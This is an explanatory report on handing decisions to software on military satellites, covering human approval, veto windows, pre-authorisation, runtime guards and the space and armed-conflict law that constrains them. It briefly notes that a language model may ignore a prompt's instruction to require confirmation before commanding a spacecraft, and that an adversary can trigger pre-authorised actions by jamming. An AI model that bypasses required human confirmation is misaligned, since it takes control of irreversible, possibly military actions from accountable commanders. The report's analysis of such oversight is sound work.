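# Agentic Decision-Making in Military Satellites: Authority, Doctrine and Approval Before Deployment

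## What separates software that advises from software that acts on a satellite

Agentic decision-making in military satellites is the use of software that selects and carries out actions on a spacecraft, or in the control centre that runs it, without a person approving each one. Armed forces rely on satellites for communication, navigation, missile warning and surveillance. People on the ground have traditionally chosen most of the commands those satellites receive, and software has long helped them choose. An *advisory system* proposes options or ranks data, while a person chooses and issues the command. An *agentic system* pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a sequence of actions itself. *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense*, a defence column in The Cipher Brief, compares a system that warns of a storm with one that moves the fleet to harbour before the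 rain starts.

### From the control room to orbit

A satellite consists of a bus and a payload. The *bus* is the platform, which, according to Space Connect, handles attitude control (the direction the craft points), power, communications and heat. The *payload* is the equipment the owner wanted in orbit, such as a camera or a radio relay. Both produce telemetry, a stream of measurements of their condition. The telemetry travels by radio to a *ground station*, an antenna site linked to the control centre. An *operator* at the control centre reads it and sends commands back by the same route.

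A satellite in low orbit is in view of a given ground station for only minutes at a time. Outside this *contact window*, nobody can command it unless another station or a relay satellite takes over. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 km above the equator in step with the Earth's rotation, so it stays in view of its station all day. In *Autonomy On Orbit*, Durrett quotes Phillip Cunio, an engineer at George Mason University, as saying that processors in orbit are several generations behind the best ones on the ground, which limits what a satellite can compute on board.

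Operators sit at the bottom of a *chain of command*, the line of officers and officials through which orders pass, and do not act on their own authority. They need no special permission to charge a battery, but an action that might affect another state's spacecraft can need permission from very far up. CSIS's *Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space* describes a history in which very senior levels kept the authority for anything beyond routine operations. According to unnamed sources in Breaking Defense's *US loosens some rules for offensive counterspace ops, wargaming* (2025), US Space Command, which runs American military operations in space, now holds some authorities that the president or the secretary of defense used to keep.

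Commanders work from both doctrine and rules of engagement. *Doctrine* is a force's official guidance on how it fights and who decides what. The foreword to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication 1-0, Personnel* (2022) calls doctrine "not directive" and offers it as a starting point for decisions. Whether doctrine must change before an agentic system flies is disputed. Unlike doctrine, *rules of engagement* are orders. They state when, where and how commanders may use force, and who may authorise it.

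A *military customer* is an armed force that buys a satellite, its control software, or a service from satellites that a company operates. American customers include the Space Development Agency, which plans a constellation of hundreds of satellites to track threats and pass targeting data to weapons, and the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which are working together on satellites that follow moving targets on the ground (Kratos, *AI Underpins the Pentagon's Space Ambitions*). The Space Force alone divides its buying among nine acquisition executives, each with a mission area (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Names 9 New Acquisition Execs*). The software can also come separately from the spacecraft. SmallSat News (2026) describes a flight in low orbit of Hivemind, a program that Shield AI had already used on uncrewed aircraft and fighter jets. The flight took place under a small-business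 contract that a second company, Sedaro, carried out with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Space Systems Command.

A contract of this kind gives the customer a capability, but only a commander with the relevant authority can permit the software to use it.

### An unidentified visitor

Suppose an unidentified spacecraft is 50 km from a military communications satellite in geostationary orbit and closing at 5 m/s, and the satellite should act before the distance falls to 10 km. The spacecraft will cover those 40 km in 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and thirteen minutes. It may be an inspection satellite, a derelict or a weapon. The military satellite could turn a sensor towards it, move out of its way, or only report the approach.

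The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* opens with a much harsher version, in which an early-warning satellite in the same kind of orbit has "mere seconds" to evade an attacker and the signal delay rules out human control. The physics supports this only in part. A radio signal reaches geostationary height in about 0.12 seconds, so a round trip takes roughly a quarter of a second. Nearly all of the delay comes from people noticing the threat, analysing it and obtaining approval. An object that covered 40 km in ten seconds would also be closing at 4 km/s, which is faster than a geostationary satellite moves along its own orbit (about 3 km/s) and unlikely for a craft that shares that orbit. Warning times of seconds are possible if sensors detect the attacker very late. Jamming, which the article also raises, is a better argument, since it can cut the operator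 off from the satellite even during a slow approach.

### Selecting, stopping, undoing

Whether software advises or acts depends on who selects the action, who can stop it, and whether its effect is still reversible when a person reviews it.

The first difference is who selects the action. In the close-approach case, an advisory system might compute several avoidance manoeuvres and rank them by the propellant they use; the operator picks one and sends the command. An agentic system picks the manoeuvre and fires the thrusters. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a ranking influences the operator's choice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from ExxonMobil on agents in business software, includes this among the risks of pure decision support, since poor advice can degrade the human decision even when the agent takes no action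 itself.

People usually describe human control over a system's actions in terms of a loop. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a *human on the loop*, a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, no person can intervene in time. Which of these applies depends on communication links and the operator's attention as much as on the software's design. If the satellite's software announces, when the visitor is 20 km away, that it will fire the thrusters at 15 km, the operator has 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes, to call it off. If jamming cuts the link during that time, the operator is out of the loop even though the software hasn't changed. A heavy workload can have the same effect less noticeably, because a person who supervises fifty satellites may be looking at another one. Cunio, in Durrett's article, borrows the term "fan out"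 from robotics for the number of machines that one person supervises.

Safin and Balta (2026), writing about software agents in public administration in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that a designer decides whether a person must approve an action, but whether it can be undone depends on the action itself. The same is largely true in orbit. A satellite that has turned to look at the visitor can turn back, with some interruption to its service. A satellite that has moved can return to its place only by spending more propellant, and the visitor's owner has seen it move. Requiring approval doesn't make either action more reversible, but it puts the review before the effect, which matters most for actions that nobody can undo. John Horack, an aerospace policy scholar at Ohio State University whom Durrett also interviewed, makes a similar distinction. He considers a false alarm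 tolerable when it turns a telescope, but "a whole different story" when it prompts a kinetic action, meaning a physical attack.

### The same model in either role

None of these questions is about the type of software, because the same language model (a program that produces text and can also call other programs) can serve in either role. An experiment at the German Aerospace Center shows how little separates the two roles. Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, connected such a model to a NASA simulator of a small satellite and its control software, then halved the output of a simulated solar panel.

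A monitoring program with fixed thresholds raised an alarm because the battery was at 23.5 volts, below the limit of 24.0. The operator asked for a diagnosis. The model read the current voltages, searched a store of operating procedures, concluded that the panels were producing too little power, and recommended switching off a non-essential load. At the operator's request, it prepared the command. It then called a tool that displayed the command and the reason for it, with Confirm and Reject buttons, and waited. After the operator clicked Confirm, another tool sent the command to the simulated spacecraft.

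Without the confirmation tool, the same model, using the same documents and reasoning, would command the satellite. This design relies partly on an instruction in the model's prompt that describes confirmation as mandatory, but language models do not always follow instructions. A firmer design would have the sending tool refuse any command that an operator has not clicked to confirm.

Campanelli and Hiebl call their system agentic, but under the definitions used here it is advisory, because a person approves every command that changes the state of the spacecraft. This mismatch is common. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic AI by its ability to plan independently and act in several steps with little or no human input. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026)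 uses the word for a design for the Brazilian armed forces in which agents plan, query sensors and suggest evasive manoeuvres, but a person must approve every recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. A customer who sees "agentic" on a product sheet therefore learns something about how the software works but very little about what it is allowed to do.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) state in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. Zheng and colleagues turn this principle into a procedure with two scales. Reviewers first assess what an agent is able to do, which sets the upper limit on what it can be permitted to do. They then decide how much to permit, given the possible harm, whether the actions can be reversed, and the organisation's readiness to answer for them. A very capable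 agent may therefore be permitted only to advise. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) reviews work that places a language model inside the control loop as the spacecraft's operator. Its own model instead designs and analyses experiments offline and never commands the vehicle.

The model still matters, because a commander has good reason to withhold authority from a program that makes frequent mistakes. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) presents a language model for maintaining spacecraft power systems. The paper keeps the model as a copilot for now, but foresees humans granting it the authority to issue commands once models surpass human ability and someone has resolved who bears responsibility. Better training might meet the first condition, but it will not settle who is responsible.

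*USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit* (U.S. Space Command, 2025) describes a planning summit where software advised but did not act. The command brought together more than 70 leaders on 18–21 November 2025. Four teams gave three AI tools doctrine, manuals and procedures that staff had selected, and the tools drafted material for the command's 2026 campaign order. Staff then verified the output, an arrangement that one organiser called "AI generated, human curated". People chose what went into the order and could discard any draft, and no satellite moved as a result of a draft. The news release doesn't report how many errors staff caught, so it shows how the work was divided but can't establish how well staff checked it. By contrast, in the flight that AFRL (2026) reported in July 2026, a neural network controlled where a small satellite pointed, without human intervention.

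### Decision trees, fixed and otherwise

Many proposals combine autonomous action with human control. In *Agentic AI*, Armagno and Crider (2026), two retired Space Force generals, call for agents that execute tasks at machine speed, but also insist that humans keep the ultimate decision within the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. These demands are compatible only if somebody determines which actions belong to that chain. Jamming another satellite's sensors probably does, while an evasive manoeuvre probably does not.

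Each item on such a list is a *delegated decision*, a named action that a system may take itself, under stated conditions, on the authority of a named commander. It requires *pre-authorisation*, which is approval in advance for an action if set conditions are met. For the communications satellite, a commander might delegate one avoidance manoeuvre that changes its speed by at most 1 m/s, if an unidentified object comes within 15 km and is still approaching.

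Engineers can write a decision like that as a *decision tree*, a branching set of conditions that ends in an action. Satellites have carried fixed trees for decades, such as one that switches off non-essential loads if the battery voltage drops below a limit. Such software acts without waiting for human approval. Horack recalls that the automated network around NASA's Compton Gamma Ray Observatory, a 1990s spacecraft, alerted other spacecraft to a burst of gamma rays, and some of them turned their telescopes towards it without human instructions. Yet a fixed tree is not agentic in the sense used here, because people selected the action when they wrote the branch. Whoever approved the tree could read all of it. It can still go wrong because of a faulty sensor or a situation that nobody foresaw, but an investigator knows which branch ran, who wrote it and who approved it.

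In an agentic system, software may choose the branch, fill in the action or propose new branches, each of which leaves the commander less to review beforehand. Suppose the decision tree for the close approach offers "turn", "move" and "report". If an agent chooses among them based on its own assessment of the approaching object, the commander has approved all three actions but not the reasons for taking one. If the agent also works out the direction and size of the manoeuvre, the commander has approved only a range of possible manoeuvres. If it writes a new branch, the commander has approved letting the agent write branches but has not seen the action.

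One remedy, which *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (2026) proposes for communications satellites, is to keep the agent in the control centre on the ground. The agent translates an operator's plain-language aims into control policies, tests each in a *digital twin* (a detailed simulation of the real network), and sends the satellites only compact policies that have passed. This makes the satellites more predictable, but passing the tests does not by itself give a policy the missing authority, because a simulation cannot approve it on a commander's behalf.

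*Satellite Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to an answer by dividing the work into three steps. The language model proposes a sequence of actions. Fixed tools then check it for physical problems such as overheating or an unsafe trajectory. Finally, flight software or ground operators authorise the actions based on safety classes that people set beforehand, not on the model's judgement at the time. On the communications satellite, flight software might be allowed to approve turning a sensor by itself, while firing the thrusters might require an operator's approval. Whoever assigns actions to these classes is exercising command, whatever their job title, so a military customer would want a named commander to be responsible for the assignments.

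A *runtime guard* can enforce such limits in flight. It is separate, simpler software that checks each command against fixed limits and can block the command or switch to a backup. In the example, it would block any manoeuvre above 1 m/s, however the agent arrived at it. It would allow a 0.8 m/s manoeuvre away from a harmless derelict, because the limit applies to the size of the manoeuvre and not the reason for it. If the commander wants the system to move only for certain kinds of approaching object, the conditions of the delegated decision must specify them in terms that the satellite's sensors can measure.

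## Choosing which decisions to hand over, by consequence and by time

Before a commander can set conditions for a delegated decision, someone must work out which decisions are worth delegating. That depends largely on how much harm a wrong action would do and whether there is time to ask a person first. Harm and urgency do not always increase together. An imaging satellite that sees cloud ahead has about a minute to pick another target, and a mistake loses one picture. A plan to interfere with another state's satellite can usually wait for days, but a mistake could begin a conflict. Both decisions are easy to classify. The difficult ones, such as evading an attacker, have serious consequences and leave little time.

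### From fault recovery to interception

Nine decisions cover most of what a military satellite might do on its own. *Re-tasking* means pointing a sensor at something other than the planned target. *Close inspection* means flying near another spacecraft to examine it. *Interference* degrades another satellite's work, for example by jamming its radio or dazzling its camera with a laser, and *interception* physically destroys a satellite or missile. The ranking runs from least to most consequential.

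| Decision | Can someone undo it? | Effect on other states' property | Fuel or service lost | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault recovery | Usually | None | Service stops for minutes to days | Very low |
| Image selection | Yes, if the satellite keeps the originals | None | Someone may miss an image they needed | Very low |
| Re-tasking | The sensor can turn back, but the missed view is gone | None | The planned observation | Low |
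| Collision avoidance | Only by spending more fuel | None directly, though it can create a new close approach | A little fuel | Low |
| Response to jamming (new frequency, beam or route) | Mostly | The new signal may disturb another user | Some users lose capacity | Low to moderate |
| Evasion of a suspected attacker | Only by spending more fuel | None directly | Fuel, and perhaps coverage | Moderate |
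| Close inspection | The satellite can withdraw, but the other side has seen it | Risk of collision | Fuel | High |
| Interference | Jamming ends at once; a strong laser can do lasting damage | Degrades or disables a satellite | Little | Very high |
| Interception | No | Destroys the target and may scatter debris | The interceptor | Highest |

This order is a judgement, and circumstances can change it. Collision avoidance and evasion may use the same thruster firing and differ only in the object being avoided. Debris does not react, but an inspection satellite may follow, and its owner may learn the range of the evading satellite's sensors from the manoeuvre.

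Fuel matters more than its small place in the table suggests. In August 2026, General Stephen Whiting, who heads US Space Command, complained of a "psychology of scarcity" in which the need to save fuel often overrides the manoeuvres commanders want, according to Defense Daily's *SPACECOM Officials See Use For, And Threat From, Space Fires*. Software that dodges too readily would make this worse, since an adversary could make a satellite use up its fuel with a few easy feints.

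### What already runs without approval

Spacecraft have made the least consequential of these decisions for more than 25 years. In May 1999, NASA engineers gave a program called Remote Agent control of the Deep Space 1 probe during several days of tests. They supplied goals, and the program worked out the commands and recovered from simulated faults. A timing error in its code also halted it, and controllers had to step in. Later, software on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite spent more than a decade searching the satellite's images for events such as eruptions and floods and scheduling follow-up pictures. Both programs commanded only the spacecraft that carried them.

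Dynamic Targeting, a newer technique, shows how little time such decisions can leave. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*, calculate that a satellite at 500 km looking 45 degrees ahead sees a place about 74 seconds before passing over it. In that time it must take an image, move the data to a processor, look for cloud or heat, work out where to point, turn, and take a second image. CogniSAT-6 uses one camera for both images and must swing it back through 40 to 50 degrees, so the team proposed starting the swing before the analysis had finished. JPL, the NASA laboratory that developed the technique, reports in *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth Observing Satellites Smarter* that the satellite completed the process in under 90 seconds without human involvement in a 2025 flight test. Chien and colleagues note that Japan's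 GOSAT-2 already avoids clouds this way routinely. Ubotica, the Irish company that worked with JPL on CogniSAT-6, has since demonstrated onboard scheduling for maritime surveillance (SatNews, *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance*, 2026).

Software aboard satellites is less dependable at recognising objects. Planet (2026) reports 80% accuracy for the first object detections made aboard its Pelican-4 satellite, in an image of Alice Springs from 25 March 2026. On another satellite, YAM-9, operators can ask a small language model in plain words to look for bridges or floods. Channel 24's *Спутник впервые самостоятельно определил, что он видит из космоса* reports that the model was 88.2% accurate on 7,960 images in ground tests, but it had run only twice in orbit. The two figures measure different tasks. Either level of accuracy would be good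 enough for deciding which pictures to send first, provided that the satellite keeps the rest, but not for firing a thruster because the software had labelled an approaching object hostile.

Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, has by far the most experience with satellites that move themselves. In its half-yearly report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) counts 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by the second generation between December 2025 and May 2026. The total is 207,152, or about 1,140 a day. Including the previous half-year, Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, reports more than 355,000 for the year, over three times the number in 2024. The onboard system starts a manoeuvre when it estimates the chance of a collision to be above 3 in 10 million, while the industry's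 usual threshold is 1 in 10,000.

At this volume, human approval would achieve little, even if SpaceX could staff it. Spending ten minutes on each case would take 190 hours of work a day, or about 24 people on eight-hour shifts. But a case just above the threshold has only about a one in three million chance of being a collision, so approvers would almost never see a real one and would soon be approving cases without checking them.

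Judging each action on its own can understate the risk of delegating it. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor whom Pultarova interviewed, estimates that each manoeuvre leaves a remaining collision risk of about one in a million. That is negligible for one manoeuvre, but over a million manoeuvres the chance of at least one collision is about 63%, if the risks are independent. A commander who delegates a decision is approving every future use of it, and should assess the combined risk. Unnecessary manoeuvres also waste fuel. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs a space-safety association, told Pultarova that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts", because nobody can predict air drag well enough to separate real threats from statistical noise.

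This record gives a military customer only limited assurance. SpaceX supplied the figures itself, and they count manoeuvres rather than correct decisions. Starlink satellites are numerous and replaceable, while a military communications satellite may be one of a handful. Most of the objects Starlink satellites avoid also follow predictable paths, but the record does include another government's spacecraft. Starlink satellites moved 1,057 times in those six months to avoid Yaogan-36 04C, one of a Chinese series that Western analysts generally regard as military. SpaceX lists these manoeuvres among its ordinary traffic. The other side evidently learns very little from a thousand small, predictable movements made under a published threshold, and a military customer could use the same approach for its own collision avoidance.

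### R2C2, the Space Force's control software

The Space Force's best-known attempt to automate manoeuvres leaves the choice with a person. Rapid Resilient Command and Control, or R2C2, is cloud-based control software for satellites that move often. According to Breaking Defense's *New C2 software for mobile satellites will support future orbital warfare ops* (2024), the plan was for R2C2 to fly every satellite of Delta 9, the orbital warfare unit. Delta 9's fleet includes the satellites that inspect other states' spacecraft near geostationary orbit.

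In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops—and Eyeing More*, Kelly Hammett, who runs the office behind R2C2, described how the software works. An operator asks for a plan, compares several versions, chooses one and presses a button. The software then uploads a complete series of manoeuvres. Previously, operators sent one command and waited for a report before sending the next. Under this report's definitions, the planning is advisory, and the satellite carries out a sequence that a person has selected.

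Hammett wants to go further when a satellite is under attack. "We can't have men in the loop responding to those things," he told the same conference, because of the speed and number of the threats. Lieutenant General Dennis Bythewood commands the forces that would use such software. In DVIDS's *Space Force Delivering in Combat Operations Today, S4S Commander Says* (2026), he expects automation to handle much of the work of large constellations but orbital warfare to remain more hands-on. The two positions are compatible if Hammett means only the last-moment defence of a single satellite. If he means orbital warfare in general, the office that buys the software and the command that uses it want different things. A contractor should find out which he means before writing any code.

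R2C2 has also fallen behind schedule. In March 2025, Hammett told DefenseScoop that nothing new would come to Delta 9 after 2026 unless it ran on R2C2. His office had planned to move 15 to 25 existing programmes to the system in two years. By early 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space RCO Adopts New Approach to Fielding Cloud-Based, Consolidated C2 System*, he conceded that the office had "not been able to effectively bring those flying programs in", and he gave no new date. Old ground systems caused the difficulty, and an agentic system would also have to work with them.

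### Where the time goes

The time an approval takes is the total of all its steps. Someone has to detect the object, wait for a link to the satellite, assess what is happening and obtain permission. The command then has to reach the satellite, which has to turn and fire its thrusters.

Signal travel accounts for almost none of this time, as with The Space Review's early-warning satellite. The round trip to geostationary orbit takes a quarter of a second, about one part in 11,000 of a 45-minute approval. Some advocates of autonomy nevertheless attribute most of the wait to physics. *The End of the Passive Satellite* (White, 2026) describes the lag between an operator's seeing a threat and sending a command as "the speed-of-light delay" and calls it a fatal vulnerability, but that lag arises inside the control centre, before any signal has left the antenna. Light delay does matter far from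 Earth. Radio signals took several minutes to reach Deep Space 1, and such delays are one reason NASA developed autonomy for probes first.

Detection adds a much longer delay. Conventional systems observe an object only a few times a day and take several hours to check for close approaches, according to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which describes the company's own tracking network. That network uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, the small cameras satellites use to find their orientation, and returns results in minutes. In the close-approach case, the approaching object comes 18 km nearer for every hour that detection is late.

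A satellite, even a geostationary one, may also have to wait for a link while the ground antenna it uses serves another spacecraft. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force SCAR Program Expands Commercial Satcom Strategy* reports that the network that controls US government satellites has 19 antennas, and cites a 2023 review by congressional auditors that found the network ageing while demand rose.

Assessment is slow partly because the control systems are separate. Each of the Space Force's ground systems serves one mission and needs much manual work, so the Pentagon's innovation unit is looking for software to connect them (Jamison (2026), in *DIU Seeks Prototype Data Fabric to Modernize Space Force Tactical C2*). Who can then give permission can depend on the kind of action. At the symposium Defense Daily covered, Lieutenant General Richard Zellmann, Whiting's deputy, said that other regional and functional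 commands now control ground-based satellite jamming because they must time it with their own operations. Space Command keeps control of orbital warfare. Two officers with the same information may therefore wait quite different lengths of time for an answer.

Civilian cases show how widely the total time varies. In 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) monitored a predicted close approach between its Aeolus satellite and a Starlink satellite for about a week. Its staff contacted SpaceX five days before the encounter, learned within a day that SpaceX did not plan to act, and moved Aeolus. NASA says coordination by telephone and email can stretch a manoeuvre over several days. In a later experiment, one of NASA's four Starling satellites accepted responsibility through a shared screening service, then planned and flew its own manoeuvre to avoid a Starlink satellite. Staff who have a week will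 often use it, because the prediction improves while they wait, so the long civilian times are not the minimum needed.

SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 in which another operator's satellite manoeuvred without notice. The expected distance at which it would pass a Starlink satellite fell from about 9,000 metres to about 60, with five hours left before the pass. The Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour of the detection. SpaceX says that the avoidance might have failed if tracking and screening had been slower or if the reaction had required human approval. The timings support the point about tracking much better than the point about approval. Four hours were left after the first, which was ample time for a 45-minute approval unless the operator had nobody on duty with the authority to give it.

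### The close approach, with and without a link

In the close-approach case, the visitor reaches the 10 km limit after 8,000 seconds, or 133 minutes. If approval takes 45 minutes, 88 minutes remain to confirm the track, wait for an antenna, plan the burn and carry it out. The approval time is an assumption, as armed forces do not usually publish such figures. On these numbers there is no need to delegate the manoeuvre. If the sensors first notice the visitor at 30 km, only 67 minutes remain before it reaches the limit, and 22 after approval, which makes the plan fragile but still allows a person to decide.

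Suppose that somebody jams the command link for three hours, starting at detection. The visitor reaches the 10 km limit 47 minutes before the link returns. At a steady 5 m/s, it could reach the satellite two hours and 47 minutes after detection, while the link is still jammed. Even if approval were complete on the ground, nobody could send it to the satellite.

The effect of jamming depends on which sensors can see the visitor. If a ground telescope or another satellite is tracking it, officers can assess the visitor and approve a response while the link is down, and a two-hour jam does no harm provided that it ends in time for the command and the burn. If the threatened satellite carries the only sensor that sees the visitor, officers get no tracking data until the link returns. The 45 minutes then start when the jamming ends, so a jam longer than about 88 minutes leaves too little time.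 A second tracking source may therefore be a better purchase than an agent.

The three-hour jam is an assumption. US officials report jamming, laser dazzling and cyberattacks against satellites daily or nearly so, according to Military Times, and Bythewood says in DVIDS's *Bythewood* (2026) that commercial operators also report jamming of their satellites. Neither account gives the frequency of jamming that affected command links. Most jammers target the signals users send or receive, such as navigation or communications, and these can fail while the operator still controls the spacecraft. A military customer therefore needs the record for its own command links, including how long each outage lasted. A commander could well decide differently if the longest outage in ten years was twenty minutes.

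The calculation also treats the approach as a straight line at constant speed, but a coasting object in orbit does not move that way relative to its neighbour. Suppose a visitor starts 50 km directly behind the satellite, closing at 5 m/s, and then coasts. Under the standard equations for relative motion near a circular orbit, it has drifted about 23 km higher after 8,000 seconds and is still nearly 30 km away. It never comes within 10 km on that pass. The straight line is therefore a cautious assumption for planning. A visitor that does follow it is unlikely to be a derelict, because somebody has to steer it to keep it on that line. Objects arriving from other directions follow other curves, and flight software would need to compute the actual path.

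### Encounters that leave only seconds

Head-on encounters between satellites in low orbit are rarely a surprise, because both orbits are usually known hours or days ahead. But if one satellite has manoeuvred late or nobody was tracking it, the other may detect it only as it approaches. The two close at about 15 km/s, so detection at 1,500 km leaves 100 seconds, which is too short for any approval chain. Late manoeuvres do happen, as the Starlink case shows, but the warning there was still five hours.

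Missile interception leaves very little time for a decision. A long-range missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and an interceptor meant to strike during this *boost phase* has to arrive before they stop. The interceptors that the United States plans to put into orbit under its Golden Dome missile-defence programme face this limit. If, for illustration, detection and tracking take 45 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 100, a three-minute burn leaves 35 seconds for the decision and a five-minute burn leaves 155. One officer at a console could press a button in that time but could not consult anybody.

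When time is too short for the chain of command, the commander can give the authority to software or to a person who is already watching the screen. Advocates of autonomy tend to overlook the second option, which requires no new code. The reported transfer of some powers from the president and the defense secretary to US Space Command is a step towards delegating authority in this way. If a duty officer can approve an evasive manoeuvre in five minutes, most of the argument for autonomy based on geostationary approaches no longer applies. But the officer still can't help when the link is down, and 35 seconds is very little time to understand a missile warning.

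### What an early burn saves

Acting early is cheap, because orbits amplify small changes. Suppose that a satellite fires its thrusters briefly in its direction of travel and gains a small speed Δv. If its orbital speed is v, the average radius of its orbit grows by the fraction 2Δv/v. By Kepler's third law the time for one orbit grows by one and a half times that fraction, 3Δv/v. After an orbit of length T the satellite is late by 3ΔvT/v, and since it travels at speed v, it is 3ΔvT behind the place where it would have been. Over any whole number of orbits lasting a total time t, the displacement is therefore

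distance = 3 × Δv × t

At 550 km, one orbit takes about 5,730 seconds. If a satellite changes its speed by 1 cm/s two orbits before a predicted crossing, it arrives 344 metres behind its old position. Moving that far in the last 100 seconds would take a change of about 3.4 m/s, more than 300 times as much. The delay helps where two paths cross, because the satellite reaches the crossing point after the other object has gone. If two satellites meet exactly head-on, a delay only changes where they meet, so one of them has to change height or move sideways.

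The formula doesn't apply to the close approach, which lasts less than a tenth of a geostationary orbit. In 8,000 seconds, a forward burn of 1 m/s displaces the satellite by about 7.7 km, close to the 8 km found by multiplying speed by time. After a full orbit, the satellite would be 258 km behind and well outside its assigned position. Acting early still reduces the burn needed. If we approximate the motion as a straight line and the visitor does not follow, the satellite can pass 10 km clear of it by moving sideways at about 1 m/s when the visitor is 50 km away. At 15 km, the same clearance takes 4.5 m/s. The delegated decision described earlier, a burn of at most 1 m/s once the visitor is within 15 km, would let the visitor pass less than 3 km away. A commander who wants 10 km would have to raise the limit or set the trigger farther out.

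Acting early means deciding with poorer information. Nathan Benz, who managed the Starling experiment, told NASA that his team occasionally makes a manoeuvre that later data would have shown to be unnecessary. Waiting reduces false alarms, but each remaining manoeuvre uses more fuel. An automated system that can plan and fly a burn in minutes lets its operators put off the decision until the data are better.

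### Approval, veto, pre-authorisation or no delegation

Approving each act individually suits decisions that are few, serious and slow, such as whether to approach another spacecraft for close inspection. The inspecting side chooses when to begin, so its commander can take as long as necessary to decide. But if the two spacecraft drift dangerously close, the inspecting satellite should be able to retreat at once. The commander can approve that retreat in advance and still keep the decision to approach.

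A *veto window* keeps a person on the loop by giving them a set time to stop an action the system has announced. This suits decisions where the system is usually right but a person might have information it lacks, such as that a visiting spacecraft belongs to an ally. The operator doesn't have to approve every routine case. The weakness is that silence counts as consent, even when the operator is busy or cut off. A stricter version would let the system act only after the control centre acknowledged the announcement, but jamming the satellite's communications would then prevent the action.

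Pre-authorisation is the only one of these arrangements that lets a satellite act on its own when the link is down, and the only practical one for Starlink's volume or Dynamic Targeting's 90 seconds. It also lets the commander think without pressure, weeks before the event. But the commander has to foresee the circumstances, and an adversary who learns the conditions can trigger them. If loss of the link is one of the conditions, an adversary with a jammer can choose when the satellite begins to act alone. A sensible commander would combine that condition with others, such as a measured distance and a limit on how many burns the satellite may make before a person reviews them.

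The case against delegation is strongest for interference and for intercepting another satellite, because these actions do the most damage and the commander usually sets their deadline. Without delegation, a satellite may be lost or an opportunity missed because nobody could give permission in time. Refusing to delegate is hardest to sustain in boost-phase defence, where withholding authority from both officers and machines amounts to letting the missile through.

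For the communications satellite, the calculations suggest handing over some decisions and leaving others to a person. Turning a sensor towards the visitor has little consequence, so the commander can pre-authorise it. While the link works, a person has time to approve the manoeuvre. If the link fails, the satellite could wait 83 minutes, until the visitor is 25 km away, and still pass 10 km clear with a burn of about 2.2 m/s. If the link returns during that time, the decision goes back to a person.

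## Checking the decision against space law and the law of armed conflict

An evasive burn that makes military sense can still break the law. When a person approves each manoeuvre, a legal adviser can consider the facts at the time. If software is allowed to act while the link is down, the adviser has to assess in advance every situation the approval covers.

The check involves three bodies of law. The space treaties set duties that apply in peacetime and largely continue in war, although a state defending itself may suspend those that conflict with its defence. The UN Charter governs when a state may use force. The *law of armed conflict*, also called international humanitarian law, governs how states fight once an armed conflict has begun.

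No international court has ruled on the use of force between satellites, so lawyers rely on two unofficial manuals. The McGill Manual covers peacetime and has 52 rules, which 80 experts agreed on, according to Breaking Defense's *New legal manual on peacetime military space activities could aid norms drive* (2022). The Woomera Manual has 48 rules and also covers crisis and war. Dale Stephens, one of its editors, and Joanna Jarose explain in the Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024) that the editors consulted 24 states and left some questions open because states had done too little to settle them. According to ISMLLW (2024), a society of military lawyers, the Woomera project grew out of dissatisfaction with the McGill project, which critics thought described the law as experts would like it to be.

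### What a state owes in peacetime

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the major space powers. Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. If a self-directing vehicle set off a diplomatic crisis, a scenario raised in The Space Review, the state would be responsible to other states whether a person or a program chose the command. National law and the chain of command determine which officer or company answers for it at home.

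A company's activities in space also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. This duty concerns the company's activities as a whole, so a government can supervise them through licence conditions, reports and inspections without seeing each manoeuvre. A stricter reading, that someone must always be watching, becomes more persuasive as the software gains freedom, because a regulator can hardly supervise a company's agent without being able to find out what it can do.

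Article VIII raises a similar doubt, since the state that registers a satellite retains "jurisdiction and control" over it. A satellite that acts alone probably does not breach this provision. States' registers still include many dead satellites that nobody can command, so "control" is better understood as legal authority than as the ability to send commands.

Article IX matters most for the manoeuvre itself. It requires states to act with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of other parties. A state must also consult others before going ahead with a planned activity if it has reason to believe the activity would cause potentially harmful interference with their peaceful activities. A two-hour approach leaves no time to consult, but a state that loads a jamming response onto a satellite has planned it months earlier, and the duty to consult arguably arises then. Against this, nobody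 knows at that stage whom the response would affect or whether it will ever run. States have almost never used the consultation procedure, so practice does not settle the point.

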